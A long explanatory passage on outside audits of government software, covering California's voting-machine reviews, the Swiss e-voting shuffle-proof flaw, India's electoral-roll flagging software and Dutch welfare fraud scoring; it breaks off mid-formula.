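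The state had deliberately chosen the harsher test. *Overview of Red Team Reports* (Bishop, 2007) says the teams were to make no assumptions about safeguards that vendors or counties might have adopted. The rules also assumed that attackers would know the source code, because code can leak and employees can abuse their position. Sequoia itself accepted that the testers should know the system well. When the source code reports came out on 2 August, Blaze replied to the vendors that the attack teams had succeeded because the machines' built-in security did not work.

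Seals were a weak safeguard against the vulnerabilities found. Sequoia insisted that nobody could remove a seal without leaving a trace, but Vigna and colleagues had easily bypassed the protections that the company's own representatives had set up. The paper record was a better safeguard, but Blaze and colleagues found that an attacker who altered a machine's software could also make it print the wrong vote, and the voter would then have to notice the error.

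The vendors' objection about the likelihood of an attack had some merit. Blaze and colleagues had not examined any county's procedures, and they acknowledged that the practical danger depended heavily on those procedures. The teams had shown that one person could plausibly corrupt a county's results, but they had found no evidence that anyone had done so and could not say how likely such an attack was.

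### Withdrawing approval and giving it back

On 3 August Bowen withdrew approval from all three systems and restored it at once with conditions. Counties could use Diebold's and Sequoia's touch-screen machines only for early voting and, on election day, to meet federal disability-access rules, with one machine per polling place. They had to count every ballot cast on those machines by hand. Hart's electronic voting machines, which had no touch screens, and all three vendors' optical scanners could stay in general use. For every system, counties had to reinstall the software, remove modems and wireless connections, keep better records of who handled the equipment, and count more ballots by hand in close races.

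Bowen could be this strict without endangering an election partly because at least two thirds of the 8.9 million people who voted in November 2006 had used paper ballots. The counties' representative still complained, in Government Technology's *E Vote California Counties Respond to Secretary*, of an "11th-hour decision" about systems that had passed federal and state tests. But the university teams had already shown what those tests had missed, so that defence was hard to sustain.

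Bowen also penalised a vendor, ES&S, for not cooperating. In *More on the California Voting Machine Review*, the security expert Schneier expected vendors to resist future reviews more energetically because refusing to cooperate carried no penalty. He then added that Bowen had withdrawn approval from InkaVote Plus because ES&S had not cooperated. ES&S had by then supplied the missing material, and the system regained conditional approval on 2 January 2008, about a month before the primary.

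Yet Bowen's conditions fell well short of what Blaze thought necessary. They consisted largely of measures such as stronger locks and stricter procedures, which he doubted could make the systems acceptably secure. He wrote that the systems needed redesigning from scratch. Some of Diebold's approvals outlasted Bowen's time in office. The California Secretary of State's *Premier Election Solutions (formerly Diebold)* gives 27 August 2019 as the date by which the state had withdrawn them all.

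Deep technical testing has since become routine in California. The California Secretary of State's *Voting System Approval* lists a full source code review and attack testing among the steps for any new system. Commercial laboratories now do at least some of this work, but the state still chooses the examiner, rather than the vendor. For Los Angeles County's VSAP 4.0 system, the Secretary of State hired SLI Compliance, a division of Gaming Laboratories International.

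### New Jersey, where the vendor could object

Sequoia was better able to resist scrutiny in New Jersey. After the presidential primary of 5 February 2008, clerks in six counties reported discrepancies on about 60 of its machines, according to CRN's *New Jersey Clerks Want Sequoia E-Voting Investigated*. The machines' counts of voters in each party's primary did not match other records. State officials maintained that the votes themselves were unaffected. eWeek's *N.J. Bows to Sequoia Pressure* reported that Sequoia blamed poll workers for pressing buttons in an unusual order.

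Union County asked Edward Felten and Andrew Appel, computer scientists at Princeton, to examine its voting machines. On 14 March Sequoia emailed both to warn that the county would break its licence agreement if it handed any over. Felten published the email in Princeton CITP's *Interesting Email from Sequoia*. The company also promised to "vigorously protect and defend its intellectual property", according to InformationWeek's *Sequoia Threatens Lawsuit Over E-Voting Machine Review*, and the county gave way.

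The researchers gained access through an older lawsuit. Since 2004, its plaintiffs had argued that New Jersey law did not authorise fully electronic voting machines, and that the machines violated the state constitution's requirement to count every vote accurately. The Daily Princetonian's *N.J. voting technology in question after discrepancies in February vote* (2008) reported that subpoenas had gone out in the case. Judge Linda Feinberg then ordered an independent review, according to eWeek's *Court Muddies Sequoia E-voting Evaluation*.

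Appel (2008), who worked unpaid, told the court that the plaintiffs wanted to know how somebody could tamper with the machines and when the machines might miscount without tampering. These questions went well beyond the faulty party totals. That October, Appel's team reported that an attacker could replace the chip holding the vote-counting program in about seven minutes. In 2010, however, the judge let the state keep using the machines under stricter security rules.

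Sequoia used its licence to keep out researchers whom its own customer had invited, but a court could still order access. California had avoided this problem because a vendor that refused access risked losing the state's approval. Researchers without the backing of a court or regulator have to get a machine some other way, as a team studying India's voting machines did in 2010 through an anonymous source.

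### Checking an internet vote

Bishop and Wagner concluded from the Californian review that voters need a way to check results independently of the machines. They recommended paper records that voters verify and officials audit after each election, which only 16 states then required. Swiss cantons have experimented with internet voting since the early 2000s. Internet votes leave no such paper, so Switzerland relies on two other kinds of check.

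*Individual verifiability* means that voters can check that the system has recorded their own vote correctly. Each voter receives a sheet by post with a different secret code for every possible answer. If the voter chooses "yes", the system should return the code printed beside "yes". If malicious software on the voter's computer changes the vote to "no", the system returns the code for "no". The software cannot display the code for "yes" instead, because the codes exist only on the paper sheet and in the system's protected servers.

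*Universal verifiability* means that auditors can check that the final result includes every recorded vote, unaltered. To keep anyone from learning who cast which vote, several servers take turns shuffling the encrypted votes and encrypting them again, so that observers cannot trace a vote through the shuffle. This also prevents observers from seeing whether a server has swapped one vote for another, so each server must publish a *shuffle proof*, which is mathematical evidence that the votes coming out are the same as those that went in.

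### The flaw in the shuffle proof

In February 2019 Swiss Post, the state-owned postal company, published the source code of a new system that offered both checks. The Spanish company Scytl had developed the system. Federal rules required publication, but Swiss Post made researchers register and accept conditions before seeing the code. On 12 March Lewis, Pereira and Teague (2019) showed in *Ceci n'est pas une preuve* that a dishonest server could change votes and still produce a shuffle proof that passed the auditors' check.

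To build the proof, a server must first *commit* to the order in which it has shuffled the votes. A commitment works like a sealed envelope. Nobody else can read the number inside, and the server must not be able to change it later. In its simplest form, the server seals a number *m* by picking a random number *r* and publishing

C = g^*m* × h^*r*

Here g and h are fixed public numbers, and the arithmetic uses remainders after division by a large prime. The seal holds only if nobody knows how h was made from g.

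Suppose the server has a secret number *x* such that h = g^*x*. Then C equals g^(*m* + *xr*), and the server can later substitute another number for *m* by adjusting *r* to keep the exponent the same. For example, if *x* is 3, the server can seal 5 with *r* = 2, which gives an exponent of 5 + 3 × 2 = 11. It can later substitute 8 with *r* = 1, because 8 + 3 × 1 is also 11. C is the same in both cases, so nobody can tell from C alone which number was sealed.

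Cryptographers call such a secret a *trapdoor*, and the Swiss code generated its public numbers in a way that allowed someone to know it. Lewis and colleagues gave two examples of how to exploit this. In one, the first server has the random numbers used to encrypt some of the votes and replaces those votes. Malicious software on voters' computers could, for instance, send it those numbers.

Swiss Post answered that an attacker would have needed control of its secure computers and help from insiders, which does limit who could have used the flaw. But universal verifiability is meant to detect fraud even by the people who run the servers, so a flaw that only they could exploit defeated that purpose.

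### Why certification missed it

The system had gone through formal certification, and its developers had supplied mathematical arguments for its security. There is no full public account of why the flaw went unnoticed, but its nature suggests an explanation. The published method for shuffle proofs is sound as long as nobody knows the trapdoor. Reviewers who read the design would have recognised a respected method, and testers who ran the program would have seen honest shuffles produce valid proofs. The mistake was in how the code prepared a few numbers for the method. To find it, someone had to know what the mathematics assumed and check that the code met that assumption.

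Swiss Post said in March 2019 that the flaw had first been discovered in 2017 and that Scytl had not fully corrected it. Certification is of little use if nobody checks that the developer has repaired known faults. At the time, the federal government left the cantons and Swiss Post to arrange certification rather than choosing the examiners itself.

Researchers found further errors within weeks. One weakened individual verifiability. It was also in the older version that four cantons were already using, so Swiss Post withdrew that version from the national vote in May. In June the federal government dropped its plan to make internet voting a regular option. No canton offered internet voting again until 2023.

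### Open code and federal examiners

Switzerland's Federal Chancellery, which authorises internet voting, consulted academics and other specialists in 2020 and then rewrote its rules. Under the ordinance in force since July 2022, the voting system's code and documentation must be public. Anyone may study and run the code and publish the results, and the operator must offer rewards to people who report flaws. The Chancellery now commissions independent examinations of the cryptography, the software and the operator's infrastructure.

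These examinations can affect whether a system is used, because a canton needs federal permission to offer internet voting. The federal government has also capped participation at 30% of the electorate in each canton and 10% nationally, not counting some groups such as Swiss citizens abroad. A serious failure would therefore affect a minority of votes, though that could still be enough to change a close result.

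The academics the Chancellery hired to examine Swiss Post's revised system included Olivier Pereira and Vanessa Teague, two of the three researchers who had exposed the shuffle flaw. The first reports, published in April 2022, described considerable progress but called for more work. Swiss Post made further changes before the government allowed Basel-Stadt, St Gallen and Thurgau to resume trials in June 2023.

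As in California, the Swiss examiners reported to an authority that could refuse permission to use the system. But anyone can repeat a check of the Swiss code, whereas California's reviewers had to destroy their copies of the code and keep the details of their attacks confidential, so other researchers could not repeat their work. Being open to outside checks is especially useful in Switzerland because the federal government both owns Swiss Post and licenses its system. If officials were tempted to overlook a fault in their own company's product, outsiders could find and publish it.

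Swiss Post also invites the public to attack the system. In its July 2026 test, it received 85 reports, confirmed six and rated one as high-risk, according to Swissinfo's *Swiss Post reports e-voting system has no major vulnerabilities* (2026). The company said it had found no critical flaw. These results are encouraging about attacks from outside, but they are weaker evidence about fraud by insiders. A test of this kind would probably not have revealed the 2019 shuffle flaw, because an attacker could exploit it only from inside the system.

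Internet voting is still limited to a few cantons. Blick's *La Poste et Swisscom s'allient sur le vote électronique* lists Neuchâtel, Lucerne, St Gallen, Graubünden and Thurgau as the cantons offering it in the vote of 29 November 2026. Blick's article and Inside IT's *E-Voting* (2026) both report that the telecoms company Swisscom will run part of the infrastructure from 2028. Swisscom will handle public information such as ballot questions and candidates' details. Swiss Post will keep the electronic ballot boxes and every component that protects secrecy or verifiability, and remain responsible for the source code.

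## India's electoral roll software

The Californian and Swiss reviewers examined systems that collect and count votes. In India, the main dispute since 2025 has been about software that helps decide who may vote. The Election Commission of India, a constitutional body of three commissioners, owns the software and has refused to disclose even the name and version of the program that flags suspicious records.

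The software became controversial during the *Special Intensive Revision* (SIR), in which the Commission rebuilds the electoral rolls instead of just updating them. The revision began in Bihar in mid-2025 and was in its third phase by autumn 2026. Voters must fill in a new form and show that they or a relative were on the roll from the last such revision, in the early 2000s.

In the states that had finished, about 130 million names were missing from the draft rolls, according to India Today NE's *The Algorithm at the Heart of India's Voter-Roll Controversy*, an opinion article by a medical microbiologist. The Commission attributed about 27 million of these to deaths and 10 million to duplicate entries, and classed most of the rest as people who were absent or had moved. The exercise is meant to remove such names, and the dispute is over how many living, eligible people also lost their vote.

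### How the software flags a voter

ERONET, the Electoral Roll Officers' Network, dates from 2017–18. Government institutions built the first version, and Tata Consultancy Services (TCS), a large private company, developed the second, according to Tyagi, in *Who Runs ECI*. In January 2026 the Commission merged ERONET and more than 40 other applications into a single platform called ECINET. Hindustan Times' *Why ECI software ERONET is at the centre of the row* describes how the matching works:

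1. The software reads the old roll, which in many states is a paper list in a regional script, and converts the names into English.
2. It looks for the entry that corresponds to the current voter or the voter's relative, and compares names and family details.
3. If the details conflict, it marks the voter as a *logical discrepancy*. Officials then send a notice asking for documents.

The conflicts include a father's name that differs between the two records, an implausible age gap between parent and child, and several voters who claim the same parent. Each rule has a sensible purpose. For instance, if dozens of people name the same man in the old roll as their father, some of them may be falsely claiming him to get on the new one.

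The name rule works badly because Indian names have no single correct spelling in English. In Bengali script, a consonant normally carries an unwritten vowel, which English spellings render as "a" or "o", so the same surname can be Mandal on one document and Mondal on another. Alt News, an Indian fact-checking site, found that ERONET made errors with this pair and with "Mohammed" and "Muhammad", and that poor scans of the old rolls caused more errors. In Hyderabad, where the old roll is in Telugu, Qamer Fatima received a notice because the software had turned her name into "Qemar". At least 205 voters at six polling stations in her area had the same kind of problem.

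The chance of a mismatch grows with the number of words the software compares. Suppose it checks two names each for the voter and the father, and each name has a 5% chance of being spelled differently in the old roll. The probability that all four match is 0.95^4, or about 81%, so the software would flag about 19% of genuine voters. A looser comparison would treat Mandal and Mondal as the same name, but it would also match more records that belong to different people. The public does not know how much variation ERONET tolerates.

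Some age checks went wrong too. In Bengaluru, Joan Fathima's notice listed an age gap of under 15 years between her and her father, although she says it is 27. At her polling station, 87 of the 332 notices gave the same reason. A local election worker blamed the software's calculation.

By late September 2026, about 17.6 million voters in Telangana, Karnataka, Maharashtra and Delhi had received notices for logical discrepancies. The Reporters' Collective, a group of investigative journalists, obtained internal records from an earlier phase, which show that the software initially flagged 23.5 million people in Madhya Pradesh, nearly 40% of the draft roll. If even half of those flags were right, about a fifth of the names on the roll would have been false.

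### What the West Bengal figures can show

The revision caused the most trouble in West Bengal, which held a state election in April 2026. The software flagged about 13.6 million people there, roughly 18% of the pre-revision electorate.

| Stage | Voters | Share of those flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged for a logical discrepancy | 13.6 million | 100% |
| Cleared before adjudication | 7.6 million | 56% |
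| Sent to adjudication | 6 million | 44% |
| Kept after adjudication | 3.3 million | 24% |
| Deleted after adjudication | 2.7 million | 20% |

The second and fourth rows follow from the other three by subtraction. The figure of 2.71 million deletions is fairly firm, since it also appears in The New Indian Express' *ERONet at centre of ECI dispute over control of electoral-roll database* (2026), but Hindustan Times' *Audit finds Bengal-specific access curbs in ECINET code* puts removals among the flagged voters at 2.2 million, which would lower the last share to 16%. *Expense & Queues To Non-Existence* (Ray, 2026) reports that the revision deleted 11.9% of the state's electorate, but that includes people officials had removed from the draft roll as dead, absent or moved.

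The adjudicators deleted one flagged voter in five, but that figure can't be taken as the software's precision, the share of its flags that were correct. Doing so would mean assuming that every deletion was right and every cleared voter was eligible, and neither assumption is safe. The adjudicators decided whether each person had produced satisfactory documents in time, so an eligible voter whose papers were missing or late could be deleted.

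The adjudicators also had little time for each case. On 20 February 2026 the Supreme Court assigned the hearings to judges and retired judges, because the Commission and the state government could not agree on which officials should hold them. Four days later, the Court noted that about 250 judicial officers had about five million cases to decide and might need 80 days. At that rate, each officer would decide 250 cases a day, spending less than two minutes on each in an eight-hour day. The Court brought in more officers and ruled out documents submitted after 14 February. The officers finished on 6 April, but the tribunals that were to hear appeals were not fully ready before people voted.

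Precision is still uncertain because many of the adjudicators' decisions have been appealed. The Commission told the Supreme Court that about 2.22 million appeals sought to restore deleted voters and 1.61 million challenged voters whom the adjudicators had kept. Suppose each appeal concerns a different person among the six million whose cases were adjudicated. If every restoration appeal succeeded and every challenge failed, only about 0.5 million people would stay deleted, or 4% of those flagged. If the opposite happened, 4.3 million would be off the roll, or 32%. Precision could also lie outside this range, because some wrongly deleted people never appealed and some of the 7.6 million cleared earlier may have been ineligible.

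The microbiologist in India Today NE compares the software to a medical screening test, which may flag many people as long as a reliable second test follows. He asks how many of the people flagged under each rule turned out to be ineligible. The Commission is in the best position to answer, since it knows why the software flagged each voter and what happened next. It would still have to check a sample of deletions independently. In November 2026, The Reporters' Collective reported in *The Electoral Roll Project* that nearly 200,000 voters whom the Commission had declared dead were confirmed alive for village council elections.

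### Three checks from outside

Nobody outside the Commission had this data, so researchers and journalists worked with what they could collect. The Reporters' Collective first looked at people registered more than once. ERONET had a module for finding these duplicates, which the group says compared names, relatives, ages, addresses and photographs. In 2025 the group learned that the Commission had not used the module in Bihar. A state election official told the group that only the Commission's headquarters in Delhi had access to it. Local officers could hardly find duplicates by hand, because each could see only the records for their own area.

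The journalists obtained Bihar's final roll and worked with data scientists to rebuild the Commission's method. This took months because the roll was hard for a computer to read. The Federal's *EC tells SC its deduplication software was ineffective* reports that the team found about 1.45 million suspected duplicates, where a person appeared to hold two or more voter cards with matching ages and relatives' names. In several hundred thousand cases, all the personal details were identical. Reporters who visited one constituency found hundreds of people with the same photograph on two cards.

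The field visits are good evidence that real duplicates remained on the roll, but they do not show how many of the 1.45 million were real. Two people in the same district can share a common name, an age and a father's name. The Commission told the Supreme Court in a November 2025 affidavit that its module gave "variable" results, that many suspected duplicates had turned out to be different people, and that it had last used the technology in 2023. The Collective replied that the Commission was still presenting an upgraded version in August 2024.

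The Commission's answer casts doubt on the Collective's total, since the journalists had copied a method that the Commission itself considered unreliable. It also weakens the Commission's case for its discrepancy checks. Within weeks of telling the Court that matching names and ages by computer produced many false suspects, the Commission was using computer matching to question millions of voters in other states. The Reporters' Collective asked for the written instructions for these programs and received no reply.

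In Kolkata, the SABAR Institute used the Commission's own lists to check whether the flags fell evenly across the population. National Herald's *Which agency designed the algorithm for ECI to flag ‘logical discrepancy’?* summarises an interview with the institute's founder, Sabir Ahamed. In the Bhabanipur constituency, Muslims made up about 20% of the population but nearly 50% of the people flagged. If Muslims' share of the electorate is also 20%, a Muslim voter there was about four times as likely to be flagged as a non-Muslim voter.

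Ahamed also compared this with an earlier stage of the revision. In Malda, Murshidabad and other border districts, fewer than 2% of Muslims had failed to find a link to the old roll, compared with 14.3% of voters in an area dominated by the Matua, a Hindu community of Scheduled Castes. Muslims became heavily over-represented only after the Commission added the discrepancy check. The rules or the name matching are therefore a more likely explanation than missing family records.

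These results need careful reading. Indian rolls do not record religion, so researchers generally have to infer it from names. One constituency may be unusual, and National Herald has close ties to the opposition Congress party. Ahamed also suggested, without offering evidence, that someone may have primed the software to pick out Muslim names. Transliteration could produce the same pattern without intent, because many Muslim names have passed from Arabic or Persian into Bengali and then into English, and each step adds spelling variants. This would harm wrongly flagged voters just as much, but the remedy would be to improve the matching rule rather than to find someone responsible.

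The third group, Charchagram, examined the code of ECINET, a website used by election officers. When an officer opens the site, it sends the browser a program that controls which pages and buttons appear. Anyone can read this program without logging in. Saurav Rajput, a data scientist at Charchagram, read it on four days in October 2026. He found a rule that, in West Bengal, hid voters' forms and the dashboard for notices and hearings from the officers responsible for the roll and their assistants. He found no rule hiding them from these officers in any other state. Charchagram also found a function for marking certain voters as VIPs, according to the DT Next editorial *ECI process needs a through audit*.

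Rajput acknowledged that he could not see what the Commission's servers allowed, whether anyone had switched the restriction on, or what earlier versions contained. He first saw the rule on 28 September, months after West Bengal's election. Hindustan Times could not independently verify the findings, and the Commission did not answer its questions.

The restriction may have an innocent explanation, since judicial officers had taken over the disputed cases only in West Bengal. But the Supreme Court had also made the local officers responsible for satisfying the judges about voters' documents, which was hard to do without seeing the forms. The server's access logs would show whether the restriction ever took effect, but probably only the Commission and its contractors have them.

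### Trade secrets and the request for an audit

M. A. Mujeeb Ayyub, a social activist in Telangana, asked the Commission under India's Right to Information Act which software or AI platform detected errors in voter data, whether it flagged records automatically, what protected genuine voters from wrongful flags, and who reviewed the flags before officials acted on them. Hindustan Times reported that the Commission, in its reply of 16 October 2026, withheld the software's name and version under an exemption for trade secrets and intellectual property. The Commission treated the questions about AI, automatic flagging and safeguards as requests for "clarification", which the Act does not cover.

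The trade-secret argument is weak for something as basic as a product's name. According to Tyagi, the Commission had already named TCS as the developer of ERONET 2.0 in a recruitment document of December 2023. A supplier may have a legitimate interest in protecting its source code, but a list of the flagging rules and their error rates would reveal very little of that code. Banks and defence organisations undergo confidential security audits without publishing their code, as National Herald's *Why the ECINet needs an independent audit* points out, and the Commission could have offered the same kind of audit.

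The Commission had used a similar argument about voting machines. In 2009 it let Hari Prasad, an engineer from Hyderabad, try to show that someone could tamper with an Indian machine, then stopped him, saying that opening it would infringe the manufacturer's intellectual property. In early 2010 an anonymous source lent Prasad a machine. He studied it with a team that included J. Alex Halderman of the University of Michigan and Rop Gonggrijp, a Dutch security specialist.

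The team demonstrated two attacks. In the first, an attacker replaces part of the machine's display with a lookalike that shows false totals. In the second, the attacker clips a small device onto the memory chips between polling and counting and changes the stored votes. Both require physical access to the machine, and the Commission argued that its seals and procedures would prevent such access. The researchers had shown that the machines' own design did not prevent tampering, but not that anyone had ever tampered with one in an election.

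In August 2010 police arrested Prasad over the alleged theft of the machine and questioned him about his source. A court released him on bail after about a week. In 2013 the Supreme Court, ruling on a separate petition, told the Commission to introduce paper records that voters could check. The study had strengthened the case for such records, though how much it influenced the judges is unclear.

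Charchagram ran much less legal risk in 2026 by reading only code that the website sends to every visitor, but this meant it could examine only a small part of the system. The 2010 team had the whole machine, including its memory, so it could test an attack from start to finish.

Two of the Commission's members also failed to get an audit. On 29 May 2026 Commissioner Vivek Joshi asked for one, warning of a "gradual centralisation of the electoral roll database". Commissioner Sukhbir Singh Sandhu endorsed the proposal on 13 July and noted a month later that it had made no progress, according to Financial Express' *Election Commission completes Form 6 U-turn* (2026). Joshi and Sandhu could have outvoted the chief commissioner, Gyanesh Kumar, at a meeting, but the full Commission did not meet between May and August. The public learned of the request only on 23 September, when *The Indian Express*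 reported that the two men had objected to the Commission's decisions at least 14 times in ten months.

### Whether local officers really decide

The Commission's main defence is that software does not remove anyone from the roll. In its reply to Ayyub, it said that it had not developed or procured any new software for the revision, and that local *electoral registration officers* decide each case "on the basis of facts and records". A 1950 law gives each constituency such an officer, who is the legal custodian of its roll. IANS's *ECI defends ECINet architecture, says statutory powers remain decentralised* (2026) reported the Commission's position that headquarters staff cannot perform these officers' legal duties.

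Part of this defence is sound. Flagging people does not in itself remove them from the roll, and more than half of those flagged in West Bengal stayed on it without adjudication. A senior official also argued that checking family links by hand would take years. The claim about new software may also be literally true, since a programmer can add a new rule to an old system. But the logical-discrepancy category was new, and a new rule can flag millions of people even in old software.

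The claim that local officers decide depends on whether the software carries out their decisions. In Goa, local officers cleared 97 people after seeing their documents, but ERONET had no option for reversing the earlier deletions. The state election office wrote to Delhi eight times in seven days, but the final roll still omitted them. The Commission later told the Supreme Court that 88 of the 97 had successfully applied to rejoin the roll. Of the others, six were abroad and three held Portuguese passports.

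Evidence also comes from larger states. In West Bengal, the Reporters' Collective found that a software change had forced registration officers to wait for approval from more senior officials before settling a case. On 24 September 2026, Maharashtra's chief electoral officer asked the Commission to change ECINET so that registration officers could decide discrepancy cases themselves instead of referring them to a district official. The Commission agreed. The request would have made little sense if the officers could already do so.

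The 97 voters in Goa are few compared with the millions in West Bengal, and no one has shown how often the software blocked local decisions elsewhere. But the cases show that an auditor cannot tell from the law alone who controlled the roll, and would need to compare officers' recorded decisions with what the database allowed them to do.

### Letters for and against the Commission

On 23 October 2026, 80 researchers and academics published an open letter calling on the Commission and the government to cancel the revision and restore every eligible voter wrongly removed. The Hindi newspaper Jagran (2026) reports that the signatories came from institutions such as the Indian Institute of Science, IIT Delhi and the Institute of Mathematical Sciences in Chennai, and signed in a personal capacity. They said that officials were arbitrarily removing eligible people, especially the poor, migrant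 workers and marginalised communities, and that getting back on the roll was complicated.

In November 2025, 272 retired judges, civil servants, diplomats and military officers defended the Commission in an open letter that accused opposition leaders of trying to damage its reputation with unproven claims of electoral fraud.

The Commission's supporters gathered more than three times as many signatures as its critics, but neither group had examined the software or the records of flagged voters. The retired officials' knowledge of Indian administration was relevant to whether a conspiracy was plausible, but not to ERONET's error rate. The scientists were well qualified to estimate that rate but had no data. As Jagran describes it, their letter made an argument about rights and fair procedure, on which scientists have no more authority than other citizens. By contrast, Parnas's case against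 missile-defence software was technical and based on a public plan, so readers could check his reasoning themselves.

The researchers could have given a court more evidence about the deletions by organising a survey, even an imperfect one, than by collecting another thousand signatures. If they traced 1,000 randomly chosen deleted voters and checked their eligibility, they could estimate the share of wrongful deletions to within about three percentage points. The hard part would be tracing people who have moved or died, who are also the most likely to have been removed correctly.

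### The official review and the Supreme Court

The Commission began to act only after *The Indian Express* published its report. On 26 September 2026 the full Commission met and announced a committee to "double-check" that ECINET complied with the law, as Asianet Newsable's *Congress's Ramesh slams ECI, CEC Kumar over 'legally suspect' ECINet* (2026) reported. It appointed the members on 14 October. Eight are election officials and two are independent experts from IIT Bombay and the Indian Institute of Science. One of the officials, a senior deputy election commissioner, chairs the committee, which reports to the Commission.

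The committee has inside access, so it could settle some questions that Charchagram had to leave open, such as whether anyone used the West Bengal restriction. However, the committee's task is to check legal compliance. A system can give every officer the correct powers and still send notices to millions of genuine voters because of spelling differences, so the committee could approve ECINET without finding out how often its flags are wrong. The two outside experts are also heavily outnumbered, and the Commission has not promised to publish what they find.

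The Commission has meanwhile made many changes without waiting for the committee. In Maharashtra, local workers now collect documents from voters' homes, and officials hold personal hearings only in exceptional cases. New software needs the full Commission's approval. According to Hindustan Times, the Commission has also reversed its position on searchable electoral rolls, which would spare future researchers much of the work that slowed the check in Bihar. Tharoor, in *ECI’s closed-door reversals cannot substitute for accountability*, calls such reversals a "tacit admission" of failure. He is an opposition member of parliament, but Financial Express also found that the Commission had shifted its position on almost every point that Joshi and Sandhu had raised. Leaked notes from two insiders, together with protests and lawsuits, seem to have achieved more in five weeks than outside analysts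 had in a year.

The Supreme Court has intervened in the process more than in the software. It put judges in charge of disputed cases in West Bengal, which shows that it can take decisions away from the Commission. The Commission had claimed the Court's backing for its change to the online form for new voters, but on 12 October the Court said it had neither approved nor disapproved the change. Nine days later, the Commission moved the disputed questions to a separate form.

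By mid-November the two sides were still exchanging affidavits. The Commission told the Court that it had put its head of IT under a new supervisor and that "there have been and will be problems" with digital records on this scale, according to Hindustan Times' report *Election Commission*. A petitioner, Rakesh Kumar Singh, replied on 16 November that the Commission had produced no records showing that its three members had approved the disputed decisions unanimously. He asked for minutes, file notes and electronic approvals, according to Free Press Journal's report *Supreme Court*. Press coverage up to then mentions no findings from the Commission's committee and no court order for an outside examination of ECINET.

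Another petition asks the Court for an independent expert committee under a former chief justice, according to Roy, in *Plea before Supreme Court seeks expert committee headed by former CJI*. If the Court agreed, it could set the committee's scope and order the Commission to hand over server logs and the outcome of each flag. Those records could show how accurate the software was, but they would come too late for anyone in West Bengal who wrongly lost a vote in April 2026.

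## Welfare-fraud scoring in Europe

India's Election Commission withheld the name of its flagging software as a trade secret. European welfare agencies have kept similar programs secret, arguing mainly that disclosure would teach dishonest claimants how to avoid suspicion. Since 2018, campaigners, journalists and academics have challenged this secrecy in the Netherlands, Sweden and France, mostly through lawsuits and freedom-of-information requests. Amsterdam instead asked outsiders to examine its system before putting it into regular use.

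### How an agency picks whom to investigate

Fraud scoring ranks claimants by how likely they are to have received money they weren't entitled to. An agency that uses a statistical model usually works in four steps:

1. It gathers records of past investigations, including what it knew about each claimant and whether investigators found a problem.
2. A program looks for characteristics that were more common in the cases with a problem, and learns how much weight to give each one.
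3. The agency applies these weights to its current claimants, which gives each person or household a score.
4. Investigators start with the highest scores and continue for as long as they have time.

The order of the scores matters more than their values, because an agency with enough staff for 1,000 investigations can investigate the 1,000 people with the highest scores even if all those scores are low.

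Lighthouse Reports' *Junk Science Underpins Fraud Scores* describes a much simpler system, the *fraudescorekaart*, a spreadsheet and short program that more than a hundred Dutch municipalities used over two decades. A high score often led to extra checks, including unannounced home visits.

Records of past investigations are a poor guide to fraud among all claimants. If an agency used to investigate single parents more often than other people, it will have found more problems among them, and a model trained on its records may give single parents higher risk scores. The records may also mix deliberate fraud with honest mistakes. People on several income-tested benefits have more forms to fill in and so more chances to make mistakes, which means a model can give them high scores without detecting any sign of deliberate fraud.

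Being investigated harms people even when investigators find nothing. In France, a check can involve a home visit, questions to neighbours and suspended payments, according to Génération-NT's *L'algorithme de la CAF est désormais dans le viseur de 25 organisations*.

### SyRI and the court in The Hague

The Dutch government's *Systeem Risico Indicatie* (SyRI, "system risk indication") combined records from bodies such as the tax office, benefit agencies and municipalities. A law in force from 2014 allowed it to use 17 categories of data, including work, housing, property and tax. When a group of these bodies asked for a SyRI project, a processing agency replaced names with codes and linked the files. A risk model then gave each person or company points for every warning sign, with more points for less probable signs. Analysts at the social affairs inspectorate reviewed anyone who scored above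 a fixed cut-off, and the ministry could issue a *risk report* marking that person as worth investigating, without having to tell them.

Civil society groups sued the state over SyRI in March 2018. They called it a dragnet that used self-learning software, while the state described it as a simple decision tree that compared existing facts. The state refused to show the risk model or its warning signs even to the court, because people could then adjust their behaviour.

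The Hague District Court's judgment of 5 February 2020, *SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human Rights*, rests on Article 8 of the Convention, which protects private life. A government may interfere with private life for a legitimate purpose if the interference is necessary and proportionate. The court accepted much of the state's case on the purpose, agreeing that benefit fraud was costly and that the state could use new technology and risk profiles to fight it.

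The court ruled against the state on proportionality. It reasoned that a law permitting such extensive use of personal data must contain safeguards against abuse, and that SyRI's secrecy made the existing safeguards impossible to assess. People could hardly defend themselves against a risk report without knowing how the system had produced it. The state said the inspectorate had validated the model, but the court could not verify this.

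The court also could not tell whether SyRI discriminated. The government had used it only in "problem districts", which created a risk that the model would link poverty or an immigrant background with fraud. The analysts' review didn't settle the matter, because the state also kept their selection method secret. Before a project began, no independent body examined whether it needed all its data. The steering group's advice on projects was not binding, and its members came from organisations with an interest in catching fraud.

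The court therefore found the legislation "insufficiently transparent and verifiable" and declared that SyRI's legal basis did not bind the claimants or the people they represented. The government didn't appeal.

The reasoning in the SyRI case helps outsiders who have no access to a system. People who suspect that a system discriminates normally need the deployer's data to prove it. The SyRI claimants didn't have to show that the model had wrongly flagged anyone, because the court held it against the state that its safeguards couldn't be checked.

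But the judgment doesn't require governments to publish their models. The court left open whether other legal safeguards, perhaps including confidential review by an independent body, could make up for secrecy. It also refused to order disclosure of the risk models and pointed the claimants to a separate procedure in the administrative courts. Like the British visa algorithm, SyRI lost its legal basis without outsiders learning how it worked.

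### Rotterdam's model

Journalists learned far more about a system in Rotterdam. The consultancy Accenture, which built it, had promised "unbiased citizen outcomes", and a city alderman, Richard Moti, told a broadcaster that there was no bias in the algorithm's inputs or outputs. The Pulitzer Center describes these statements as very clear claims to test.

Lighthouse Reports (2023), a group of investigative journalists, made more than 100 freedom-of-information requests in a dozen countries over two years. It wanted the code, the training data and the *model file*, which stores what a program has learned from the data. Someone with only the code would know how a model was built but could not calculate anyone's score.

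Rotterdam provided the model and extensive details, but Feathers (2023), in *It Takes a Small Miracle to Learn Basic Facts About Government Algorithms*, reports that officials sent some key information by accident, including the training data, which was hidden in the source code of a file of charts. Of the four national and local systems that agencies tried to keep closed or had not opened themselves, Rotterdam's received the most complete audit, which depended on luck as well as on the law, which led the city to negotiate.

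The model used *gradient-boosted decision trees*, according to *Rotterdam Risk Scores*. A decision tree asks a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether a claimant is over 40, and ends in a number. In gradient boosting, a program builds one small tree, measures its errors, and builds the next tree to reduce them. It repeats this hundreds of times. For a claimant with characteristics *x*, the total is

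F(*x*) = b + T₁(*x*) + T₂(*x*) + … + Tₖ(*x*)

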